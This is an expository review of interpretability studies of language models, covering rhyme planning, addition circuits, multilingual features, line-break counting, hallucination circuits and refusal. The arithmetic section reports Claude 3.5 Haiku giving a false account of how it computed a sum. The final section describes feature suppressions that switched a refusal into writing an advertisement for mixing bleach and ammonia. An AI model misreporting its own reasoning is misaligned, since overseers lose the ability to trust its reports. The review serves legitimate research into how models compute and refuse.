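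Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also argue that predicting a model's later output with a probe doesn't prove that the model is planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although counting in twos needs no plan. They also tested an earlier claim of planning. They gave models the opening sentence of a children's story, asked for one more sentence introducing an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all of the model's activity at that token with its activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.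 The words before the animal also gave little sign that the model had prepared for it. For example, one sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" could describe many animals.

### Replacing the newline's activity

*Where's the Plan?* studied couplets with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activity in one run with activity from another. The researchers wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on the "fear" version, copied its activity at one token into a run on the "fright" version, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". One patched line read "and hoped that someone would appear". Each figure below comes from 100 sampled lines, with every layer patched at once.

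| Model | Rhyme changed by patching the last word | Rhyme changed by patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme is therefore readable at the newline, but the models don't use that information. They use the last word of the first line instead.

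In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, control of the rhyme shifted from the last word to the newline. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme until about layer 30 of 62. Its effect then dropped sharply, while the newline's effect rose to a peak of 63% in layer 33. They traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Substituting only what those heads carried from the last word to the newline changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, nine-tenths of the effect of replacing everything. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

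The figures are rough because the test used only five pairs of lines, and the 95% interval for that peak runs from 48% to 78%. The prompts already contained the opening words of the second line, and the researchers counted only the final rhyme, so the test can show where Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme but not whether it writes the line to fit that rhyme.

Maar and colleagues used a different intervention, called steering, on 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, 85 to calculate the intervention and 20 to test it. To switch a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", they took the average activity at one token over the "-ight" lines and subtracted the average over the "-ing" lines. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the model's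 activity at the corresponding token in a new poem.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Except in the models worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model rhymed without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Two research groups using different methods have therefore found evidence that Gemma3 27B uses the newline, making this the best-supported counterpart to the Haiku result in an open model.

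Gemma3 27B, however, does not depend on the newline alone. When Maar and colleagues stopped it from attending to either the newline or the last word, it still rhymed well, but it did badly when they blocked both. The rhyme seems to reach the second line by two routes, so the "handoff" that *Where's the Plan?* describes can't be complete.

Changing the activity at the last word of the first line does not distinguish planning from improvisation. A model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line still has to use the first line's ending, so changing the activity there amounts to changing the word it will rhyme with. Success at the newline is more informative because the newline has no sound of its own, so the model must have stored information about the rhyme there. But the model could store only the sound to match, without having chosen a word to end on.

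### Whether the rest of the line adapts

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning deals with this difficulty by requiring a representation of a later word to cause the model to write both that word (forward planning) and a context that suits it (backward planning). For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would count as backward planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

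Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, using per-layer rather than cross-layer transcoders. They had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics and let each model complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting rhymes where only the vowel matched. For up to 100 successful couplets per model, they traced an attribution graph back from the rhyme word.

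In the larger models, the graphs show a process that looks much more like improvisation than Haiku's does. Given the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen3-14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It began the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features for the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line, where other features marked that a line was ending, and attention then brought the "-ayed" rhyme features forward. The rhyme features stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

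Interventions support this description. When the researchers strengthened the features for the approaching line end near the start of the second line, the models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed the same features, those models rhymed fewer than 20% of lines, even though the test included only couplets that the models had originally rhymed.

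They next tested for planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injecting those from another couplet. The largest model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the forward condition. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the words in the middle of the line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

The changed words do not necessarily suit the new rhyme better, so the researchers compared two lines that each lacked only the last word. The model had written one normally and the other while they steered it towards the new rhyme. They then steered the model again and let it finish both lines. If it had chosen the words of the second line to lead to the new rhyme, that line should have ended in the new rhyme more often than the first, but both did so about equally often. The two largest models showed a slight difference in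 the expected direction, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there was no strong backward planning.

Jacopin cites Hanna and Ameisen as having reproduced rhyme planning on Qwen3 with cross-layer transcoders. But they used per-layer transcoders, and they found that even their largest models seldom plan far ahead when writing couplets. Their evidence for the planning mentioned in their title comes mainly from simpler tasks, such as choosing "an" before "accountant".

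The results of Maar and colleagues are more favourable to planning. They took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed the first line and the last word. The model then had to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with no sign that anything should rhyme. If it had built the line to end in an "-ick" word, the remaining words should still make that ending more likely. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the original line towards another rhyme, the models produced the new rhyme at close to the normal rate. The steered lines are better evidence because their first lines were unrelated to the new rhyme and can't have supplied words that happened to fit it.

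The two studies tested the line in different ways. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, so the middle words had less to contribute. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so they could detect a weaker effect. They also tested the two Gemma models that use the newline, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested only Qwen3.

Both sets of results are also compatible with planning over a short distance. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before Qwen3-14B wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer models in the middle of simple prose stories. The larger models sometimes built a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream", but even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit it. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and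 colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward and usually contribute towards the end of the line. In four couplets, copying those heads' activity from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect on the next word. In one pair of lines, both began "Soaring above", then one continued "where true joy will sing" and the other "bathed in golden light".

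That example diverges three words before the rhyme word, the same distance as between "like" and "rabbit" in Haiku's couplet. In the best examples from open models, the wording therefore adapts almost as early as in the published Haiku case. The larger difference is in what the model represents in advance. Haiku had features for particular words at the newline, while studies of open models mostly found representations of a sound. The closest match in an open model is a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active on the newline after a couplet's first line, where a rhyme is still due, but not after the second.

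When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards a single word, "light" or "night", its probability changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. The effect was weaker than when they steered towards whole rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

### The smallest models

Jacopin's experiments follow the Haiku protocol more closely, but on much smaller models. They use six publicly available cross-layer transcoders on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and two Qwen3 models. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme that Jacopin tried, suppressing features for the natural rhyme and injecting another word worked at only one position. In six combinations this was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. Intervening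 at the newline had no effect in any of them.

Even at the best position, the injected word became likely in only two combinations, with a probability of 48% in Gemma and 85% in Llama. It stayed below 1% in the other five. Random features and directions also had their greatest effect on the last token, though that effect was far smaller, so the location alone is weak evidence about rhyming.

In these prompts only the rhyme word was missing, so the model had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore repeated the test with prompts that stopped at the newline before the last line of a four-line poem, and collected 8,640 lines. Injecting "around" at the newline in Gemma 2 2B made "around" the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still fits the poem's rhyme scheme. The injection determined the next word, but its effect had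 worn off by the end of the line.

Among lines where "around" had not already appeared before the last word, the number ending in the injected rhyme fell from 20 to 4. The full count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but this was misleading because many of those lines merely repeated "around".

All of these tests depend on the choice of features, so Jacopin also patched Gemma 2 2B's whole state at the newline. Each pair of poems was identical up to the newline except for the last word of the third line, which sets the rhyme for the fourth. When every layer was patched, 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch. This difference could easily be chance, and the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

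The states at the newline differed between the two poems, so even in this small model they contain some information about how the third line ended, but the model doesn't seem to use it for the rhyme.

Without patching, Gemma kept the poem's own rhyme in only 357 of 1,260 lines, about 28%, so even a complete transfer might have changed no more than that. The patch changed eleven lines, still under 1% of the total. The test is also weak because Jacopin reports no control in which the same patch works at a position where it should. *Where's the Plan?* helps here because, in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, patching the last word changed the rhyme in 78% of lines and patching the newline changed it in none.

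| Study | Models | Method | Where a change redirected the rhyme | Did earlier words adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 Qwen3 models, 0.6–14 billion | Per-layer transcoders, attribution graphs, feature edits | End of the first line, mainly in the 8- and 14-billion models | Little, apart from some short phrases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion | Steering with average differences | Last word in all models; newline clearly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Yes, more than chance in all models |
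| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6–70 billion | Probes and patching | Last word in nearly all models; newline only in Gemma-3 27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6–2.6 billion | Cross-layer transcoders, feature edits, patching | Next to the rhyme word, with a large effect in two models; never at the newline | No; only the start of the line changed |

### Why the results differ from Haiku's

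The models Jacopin tested may be too small to plan rhymes, which may take more than 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin can only estimate that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times their size, because Anthropic has not published the figure. The small-model results fit this explanation but can't test it. Jacopin calls improvisation the simplest explanation for those results, while accepting that failing to find a plan doesn't prove the models improvise.

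The best evidence that planning grows with model size comes from Hanna and Ameisen's simpler tasks. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In a similar task about counting animals, small models worked out the right number but chose the wrong verb before it, writing "there are 1 dog".

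The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fell in between. They had features for the planned word but often failed to use them, and setting those features to five times their normal strength made the models write "an" much more reliably. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard for a model to learn, so training produces it only after simpler improvements run out. Ordinary training may also reduce the need for planning. When a model fails to prepare for "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

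Size alone doesn't explain the newline results. Gemma2 9B uses the newline for rhymes, while Gemma-3 12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. How developers build or train each family must also matter, but none of the four studies identifies the relevant difference. One candidate is how models divide text into tokens. When a line ends in a comma, Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge the comma and the line break into one token, whereas Gemma keeps them apart. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them apart, and they don't use the newline for rhymes. The first lines that Maar and colleagues print don't end in a comma, and still only the two Gemma models responded strongly.

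Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, might be another factor. Maar and colleagues found that it improved rhyming and most measures of planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tasks, tuned models were slightly worse at choosing "an" and much better at choosing "is".

The largest transcoder Jacopin used had 2.5 million features, compared with 30 million in the one for Haiku. A smaller transcoder may have no feature for "rabbit", so its graphs would miss a plan for that word. This could explain some of what Hanna and Ameisen didn't find in Qwen3, and some of Jacopin's results with individual features. It can't explain the patching results, because patching replaces the newline's entire state without using a transcoder, and so should have disrupted any plan that Llama-3.1-70B relied on there.

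Lindsey and colleagues found the features by starting from the word "rabbit" and tracing its causes back to the newline. Jacopin had no tool for tracing causes this way with the open transcoders, and instead searched for features whose output promotes a given word. This search mostly finds features for saying a word immediately, and may miss features that represent a word for later use. In Haiku, the features at the newline were of the second kind. Finding mostly the first kind would explain why the injected word so often came out at the start of the line. It doesn't explain the results for Qwen3, because Hanna and Ameisen also traced backward from the rhyme word and still found that the model mostly retrieved its rhymes late.

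The open studies relied largely on common rhymes and may have understated what the models can do. Planning is less useful for a word like "night", because it has so many rhymes that a model can usually find one that fits when it reaches the end of the line. A model that hasn't planned is more likely to fail with "grab it", which has few rhymes. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing rare and common rhymes in the same model.

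The Haiku position test also differs in that it injected one word, "green", while *Where's the Plan?* and most of the experiments by Maar and colleagues changed a sound. A model could store the sound at the last word of the first line and a chosen word at the newline, in which case the two kinds of test would point to different positions.

Another problem is that small models may hardly rhyme at all. Jacopin's base models needed several lines of verse before they rhymed. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed on at most 8% of the poems written for the patching test, so the test could use only Gemma.

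### What outsiders cannot check on Haiku

Anthropic has released neither Haiku's weights nor the transcoder that the team trained on it. An outsider could use Anthropic's paid service to give the model the carrot couplet many times and count how often the line ends in "rabbit", but couldn't confirm that "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline or repeat the suppression experiments. Maar and colleagues write that the findings "cannot be independently reproduced". Even Hanna and Ameisen's study of open models isn't wholly independent of Anthropic, since Ameisen works there and the research was part of its fellowship programme.

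Outsiders also can't judge how typical the published cases are. They can't repeat the position test with another poem or another injected feature. They also can't examine the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no features for planned words, to learn whether the transcoder missed those features or Haiku didn't plan the rhyme.

Anthropic's researchers could narrow that last question with the method that *Where's the Plan?* and Jacopin used. Patching the newline's whole state in Haiku would not require a transcoder or a choice of features. If patching changed the rhyme in poems where the team had found no planned words, the transcoder had probably missed something. If it had no effect, improvisation would be the more likely explanation.

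## Case studies of arithmetic, languages, line breaks and known names

In the rhyme study, the researchers expected Haiku to improvise and found that it planned. They also traced several other everyday abilities in Haiku, where most of the surprises were smaller. They usually knew roughly what steps the model would need, but not how it would carry them out.

Lindsey and colleagues found almost nothing unexpected in how Haiku handled one medical prompt. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked Haiku which one other symptom to check for. A doctor would suspect preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Haiku's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia.

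The graph contained features for preeclampsia, although the prompt never mentions the condition. Their strongest input came from the pregnancy features, followed by the blood pressure features. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common sign of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, which the graph had shown as the main alternative diagnosis. The experiment confirmed a mechanism that could be guessed in advance, much like the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, in a textbook case.

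Other medical prompts gave messier graphs. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, partly because of features for acute coronary syndrome. Those features received only weak input from any of his symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Haiku and found that the model neither recalled a memorised answer nor used the method taught in schools, which is to add the last digits, carry the one and then add the tens. To learn what each feature did, they ran 10,000 such prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted which prompts activated each feature.

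The graph shows several paths working in parallel. One path handles only approximate size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two numbers of about those sizes, which activates features for sums near 92. Another path handles only last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "6+9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. A further path has intermediate precision, and together the paths produce 95.

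The rough path doesn't have to be very accurate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick out the right one. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95, 7 from 85 and 13 from 105. The model also doesn't have to carry a ten, because the rough total already includes it.

Ameisen and colleagues call features such as "6+9" lookup table features, since they work like entries in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Some step of this kind is unavoidable. Before its threshold applies, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so for any feature *f*

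f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose *f* is meant to detect sums equal to 5. It must exceed its threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side is more than twice the threshold. At least one term on the right must also exceed the threshold, so *f* would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. The model therefore can't get from two numbers to their exact sum in one step. Someone could have worked out in advance that it would need an intermediate step, even though the lookup features may look odd at first.

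The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features.

| Features suppressed | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6", from 36 | 98 |
| "Ends in 9", from 59 | 91 |
| The "6+9" lookup features | Spread over a range of about five numbers |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider band |

The answer 98 is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence that the paths are separate is stronger, since suppressing the last-digit features left the size features mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

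Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation was false, because the graph for "95" in that conversation contained the same features as before. They note that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data but learns to add through whatever weight changes make its answers right, so the two need not agree. The false explanation looks more like a lack of insight into its own computation than an attempt to mislead, though on harder sums Haiku can write out false working before it answers.

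The "6+9" feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. In one table of astronomical observations, it was active where a period had started at minute 6, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted an end at minute 45. It was also active in academic references, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number. Haiku predicted 1995, and the graph contained five features also seen in the plain sums, along with others for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced "6+9" with "9+9", the prediction changed to 1998.

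This reuse is harder to predict than the parallel paths, because the text contains no explicit addition problem. No one has yet explained how the model detects that it should add the volume number to a year.

Nikankin and colleagues had already described parallel paths in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), arguing that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one coherent procedure. On this account, many neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and promote answers that fit it, and the right answer gets the most support overall. Ameisen and colleagues found features that closely match these heuristics, and added to the account by showing how some heuristics feed into others.

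In the "Clock" account, a model can add numbers by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a model's representations of numbers track each number's size and its position in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a dial with ten hours, 36 sits at 6 and 59 at 9. Moving 9 hours on from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. Dials of other lengths narrow down the rest of the answer.

The ten-hour dial does the same job as Haiku's last-digit path, so the Clock and the heuristics may largely be two descriptions of one process. But some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that start with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, which repeating cycles can't describe. However, Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important ones may be artefacts. For the field, Haiku's addition is therefore at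 most an unforeseen form of a mechanism that others had already proposed.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Some researchers had evidence that multilingual models favour English internally whatever language they are reading, but others had found features that belong to no particular language. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfinished sentence that asked for the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese versions.

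The three graphs were very similar. In each, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language, partly from the opening quotation mark before the missing word. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs after pruning, so the shared features did not matter equally in every language.

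The researchers then swapped each part of the computation. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The synonym features came from an English sentence but also worked in French and Chinese. The researchers set them to six times their usual strength, although about four times was enough to switch the answer in all three languages. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English sentence, produced the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

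The swaps show that the features for opposites control the result, but neither the swaps nor the graphs show how. The features seem to turn "small" into "large" mainly by changing where the model attends, and the method holds attention fixed. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their approach.

English still has a special status in Haiku. It seems to be the default language, and the model needs extra signals to use another. The features for largeness promote the English words "large" and "big" more directly than their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on separate features for saying a word in a given language. The English quotation-mark features act indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress "large" and promote its equivalents in other languages.

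To find out how common the shared features are, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them. If A is the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and B the set active in its translation, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* measured how many active features a paragraph shared with its translation, using English, French and Chinese, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared more. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and either English or French.

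An independent group has since tested this with cross-layer transcoders. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small models, with up to 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They could therefore vary the share of English in the training data, from 90% down to an even 20%. For each feature, they calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages, using the entropy

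H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

where pₗ is the fraction of its activity in language *l*. They rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores about 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever share of the training data was English. A model trained without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so the representations that languages share in the middle layers need not be English. The researchers could not have obtained this evidence from Haiku, because nobody can retrain it without English.

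Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle a fundamental property of the architecture, which goes further than their results. Their four-layer models didn't show the pattern, and the largest model they examined was Llama 3.2 1B. Swapping languages also worked less cleanly than in Haiku. When they removed one language's features from the final layers and added another's, the word in the second language became much more likely, but making it the top answer usually took further changes. They did find signs that English is the default, since a model's dominant language had fewer features that were active on most of its tokens.

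The shared features in Haiku were mostly expected, because earlier work had found them in other models. The double negative for English was unexpected, and only close tracing is likely to uncover that kind of detail.

### Counting characters to break a line

Many emails, court rulings and computer programs have lines of limited width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. Haiku still predicts line breaks well. On prose wrapped at widths between 15 and 150 characters, it usually adapted to the width by the third line.

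Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Haiku predicts line breaks. In their main example, lines were up to 50 characters wide and the current line had reached 42, leaving room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters with its space and full stop, and Haiku predicted a line break with 79% probability.

To decide where to break a line, the model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width and compare the result with the length of the next word. The graph showed all of these steps. The researchers had first tried to find them without using features, partly to learn whether features were worth the effort, and had made little progress.

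The researchers later explained that their search had gone wrong partly because they hadn't known to look for the current count and the line width as separate quantities, and hadn't expected the model to represent the width only at the line breaks. They had also begun by searching for the count along a single direction in the model's activity, but Haiku doesn't store it along a straight line. A simple probe for such a direction was misleading because it predicts the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit.

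The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the transcoder, with 10 million features. Ten of them track the character position in the line, each over its own range. For instance, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges are wider at later positions. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, brain cells in mammals that fire when the animal is at a particular location.

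These features are a coarse description of a smooth curve. When the researchers averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, the 150 points formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. The word "manifold" in the paper's title is the mathematical term for a smooth shape of this kind. The curve keeps the counts distinct, whereas on a straight line they would have to lie very close together or stretch to very large values.

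The curve also makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two quantities by taking a dot product. If the count *i* and the width *k* were single numbers, the result would be i × k, which keeps growing with both and has no peak where they are close. A simplified version with a circle in place of the real curve shows how the model avoids this. Let each number *n* be the point

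v(n) = (cos ωn, sin ωn)

where ω sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. If the head first rotates the point for the count forward by ωε, its dot product with the point for the width is

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The head responds most strongly when k − i = ε, where k is the line width and i is the number of characters so far, so exactly ε characters remain. With ε = 5, the response peaks five characters before the end of the line, whether the line is 40 or 80 characters wide.

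Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this to Haiku's curve, attending to the previous line break as the current line nears its end. The output of a single head is ambiguous. For example, the first head they examined produced similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model resolves this by adding the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum clearly indicates how many characters are left over the whole range.

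The last step depends on the next word. The most influential feature in the "aluminum" graph is active when the next word would not fit. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for the approaching end of the line. Haiku therefore already represents the word it is about to move to the next line. This resembles its rhyme planning, but over a much shorter distance.

The researchers tested the curve by erasing its six dimensions from the model's activity. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activity representing a count of 42 characters with the average for another count, the model changed whether it broke the line.

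Another test changed only the input text. The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes. They predicted that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose, and inserting it without changing the line's length did disrupt the line break. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, but a few, mainly ones common in code, had a large one. The pairs that most diverted the counting heads' attention also tended to disrupt the line break most. This is good evidence for the mechanism because it tests a prediction about how the unmodified model responds to text and doesn't depend on choosing an intervention strength.

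Work on open models is less settled. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) studied models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families and report that a model's size alone does not determine how well it handles line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of Anthropic's analysis on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a contrary result.

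Line breaking is a case of unforeseen form, since anyone could have guessed the steps but the team had not guessed how the model carries them out. It is also the best documented surprise among these cases, because the researchers described specific wrong assumptions and had tried simpler tools before turning to features.

### Familiar names and unknown answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating false information as if it were true. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a made-up name. When they gave the model a bare sentence to complete, outside a conversation, it answered pickleball. One would expect this from training on ordinary text, where such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. In a conversation, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no record of him, because later training had taught it not to guess when acting as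 an assistant.

The graph showed that the model is inclined to decline by default, whereas one might naturally guess that it answers by default and holds back when something signals that it doesn't know. A group of "can't answer" features receives input directly from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names add to this input, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

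When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to him activated features for known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model answered "Basketball".

Most of the interventions supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made Haiku produce words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

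In one test, activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline to answer, although the graph shows these features promoting refusal. Perhaps the features for Jordan were still suppressing refusal strongly enough to outweigh the change, but the researchers did not establish the cause. They also needed very strong interventions to get interesting effects elsewhere in the circuit, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The effect of the "known answer" features is therefore better supported than that of the unfamiliar-name features.

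Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown people and things, and had shown that these affect whether a model answers. The new finding is that the model declines by default. The form of this mechanism was unforeseen, like that of the lookup features in addition, but it is a bigger surprise because it reverses the obvious explanation. It is also the closest of these mechanisms to a disposition, since the tendency to decline is present in conversations on any subject. The tendency itself was expected, because Anthropic had trained the model to avoid guessing.

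The same circuit may explain one of Haiku's errors. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It apologised and declined to name one when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers.

Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, but none were active for Batson. The model invented a paper when the researchers strengthened these features in the Batson prompt, and it eventually declined to answer when they heavily suppressed them in the Karpathy prompt. Haiku seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and treated that as evidence that it had information about his papers. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that the circuit shows any deeper awareness of what the model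 knows, because the model could be guessing only from how familiar a name is.

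## Case studies of harmful requests and false explanations

Anthropic trained Haiku to decline questions it can't answer and to refuse requests that could cause harm. Lindsey and colleagues traced an ordinary refusal, a jailbreak that partly worked, and written reasoning that didn't match the model's computation. These cases are closer to safety researchers' concerns than cases of the model rhyming or adding numbers.

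### How Haiku refuses

The researchers asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Haiku refused, although it would advertise either product alone, so neither chemical's name by itself explains the refusal. Its refusals usually begin with "I apologize", and the researchers traced the graph back from the "I".

Features for cleaning and for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing those chemicals. Together with features that are active in any conversation with a user, these activate a general "harmful request" group, which activates refusal features and then features that promote the word "I". The graph also contains features for warning the user, but the assistant and refusal features suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this results from training that strongly favoured a standard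 apology, even where a warning would be appropriate.

They suppressed three groups in Haiku itself and recorded the most likely response each time.

| Features suppressed | Haiku's response |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | It wrote the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| "Harmful request" | It wrote something more like a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between user and assistant | It gave an immediate warning instead of an apology |

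The warning came late in the first case because the researchers suppressed the danger features only in the prompt, so these features could become active again when Haiku wrote the names of the chemicals in its reply. In the second case, Haiku still represented the danger but no longer treated the request as one to refuse. In the third case, Haiku lost track of its role as an assistant and warned the reader at once, because the features that normally suppress warnings had become weaker. This result is the hardest of the three to guess without the graph, since one might expect a model that has lost track of that role to become less careful.

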